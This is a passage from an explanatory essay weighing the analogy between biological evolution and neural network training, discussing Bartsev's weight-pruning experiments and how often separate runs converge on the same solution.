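If the eight clusters are equally likely, the probability that two runs end in the same one is 0.125. That probability rises to 1 if we treat relabelled versions as identical. Most proteins have no such symmetry, since swapping two amino acids usually changes what a protein does. Duplicated genes are a closer match, because either copy could take on a new role. Bartsev also cites experiments in which about 1% of 160,000 amino acid combinations preserved a protein's function and formed separate clusters. These clusters support the idea that evolution has several possible outcomes,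 but they are not relabelled copies of one another.

Bartsev then repeatedly removed the smallest weight and retrained the network, until it could do the task with 11 weights in one case and 13 in the other. Two networks that had started with six and ten neurons became nearly identical, apart from the order of the neurons and the signs of some weights. The task seems to have few solutions when a network has few spare weights.

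When Bartsev replaced the remaining weights with random numbers, the reduced networks could no longer learn. Bartsev concludes that evolution requires more structure than the function needs, and that this surplus allows multiple outcomes. The experiment shows that spare weights helped one search method on two simple tasks, but another method might have learned without them.

### What can each side claim?

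Advocates of the analogy can claim that evolution and training share some dynamics. Small blind mutations can follow a gradient on average, random changes accumulate where selection is weak, and rapid adaptation to one environment can reduce performance in the next. Researchers can reasonably use what is known about these processes in one field to form hypotheses about them in the other.

Critics can answer that none of this shows how often two runs will agree. A training run has no competing lineages, strong epistasis can trap a population even when it has many directions to move in, and much of the variety among trained networks comes from relabelling. Their case is weaker if it relies on Skriloff's result for neutral sets, because that result covers a narrow range of sizes. A better test would vary neutral-set size over many orders of magnitude, give the same tasks to evolving populations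 and to networks trained by gradient descent, and count how often separate runs reach the same function and mechanism.
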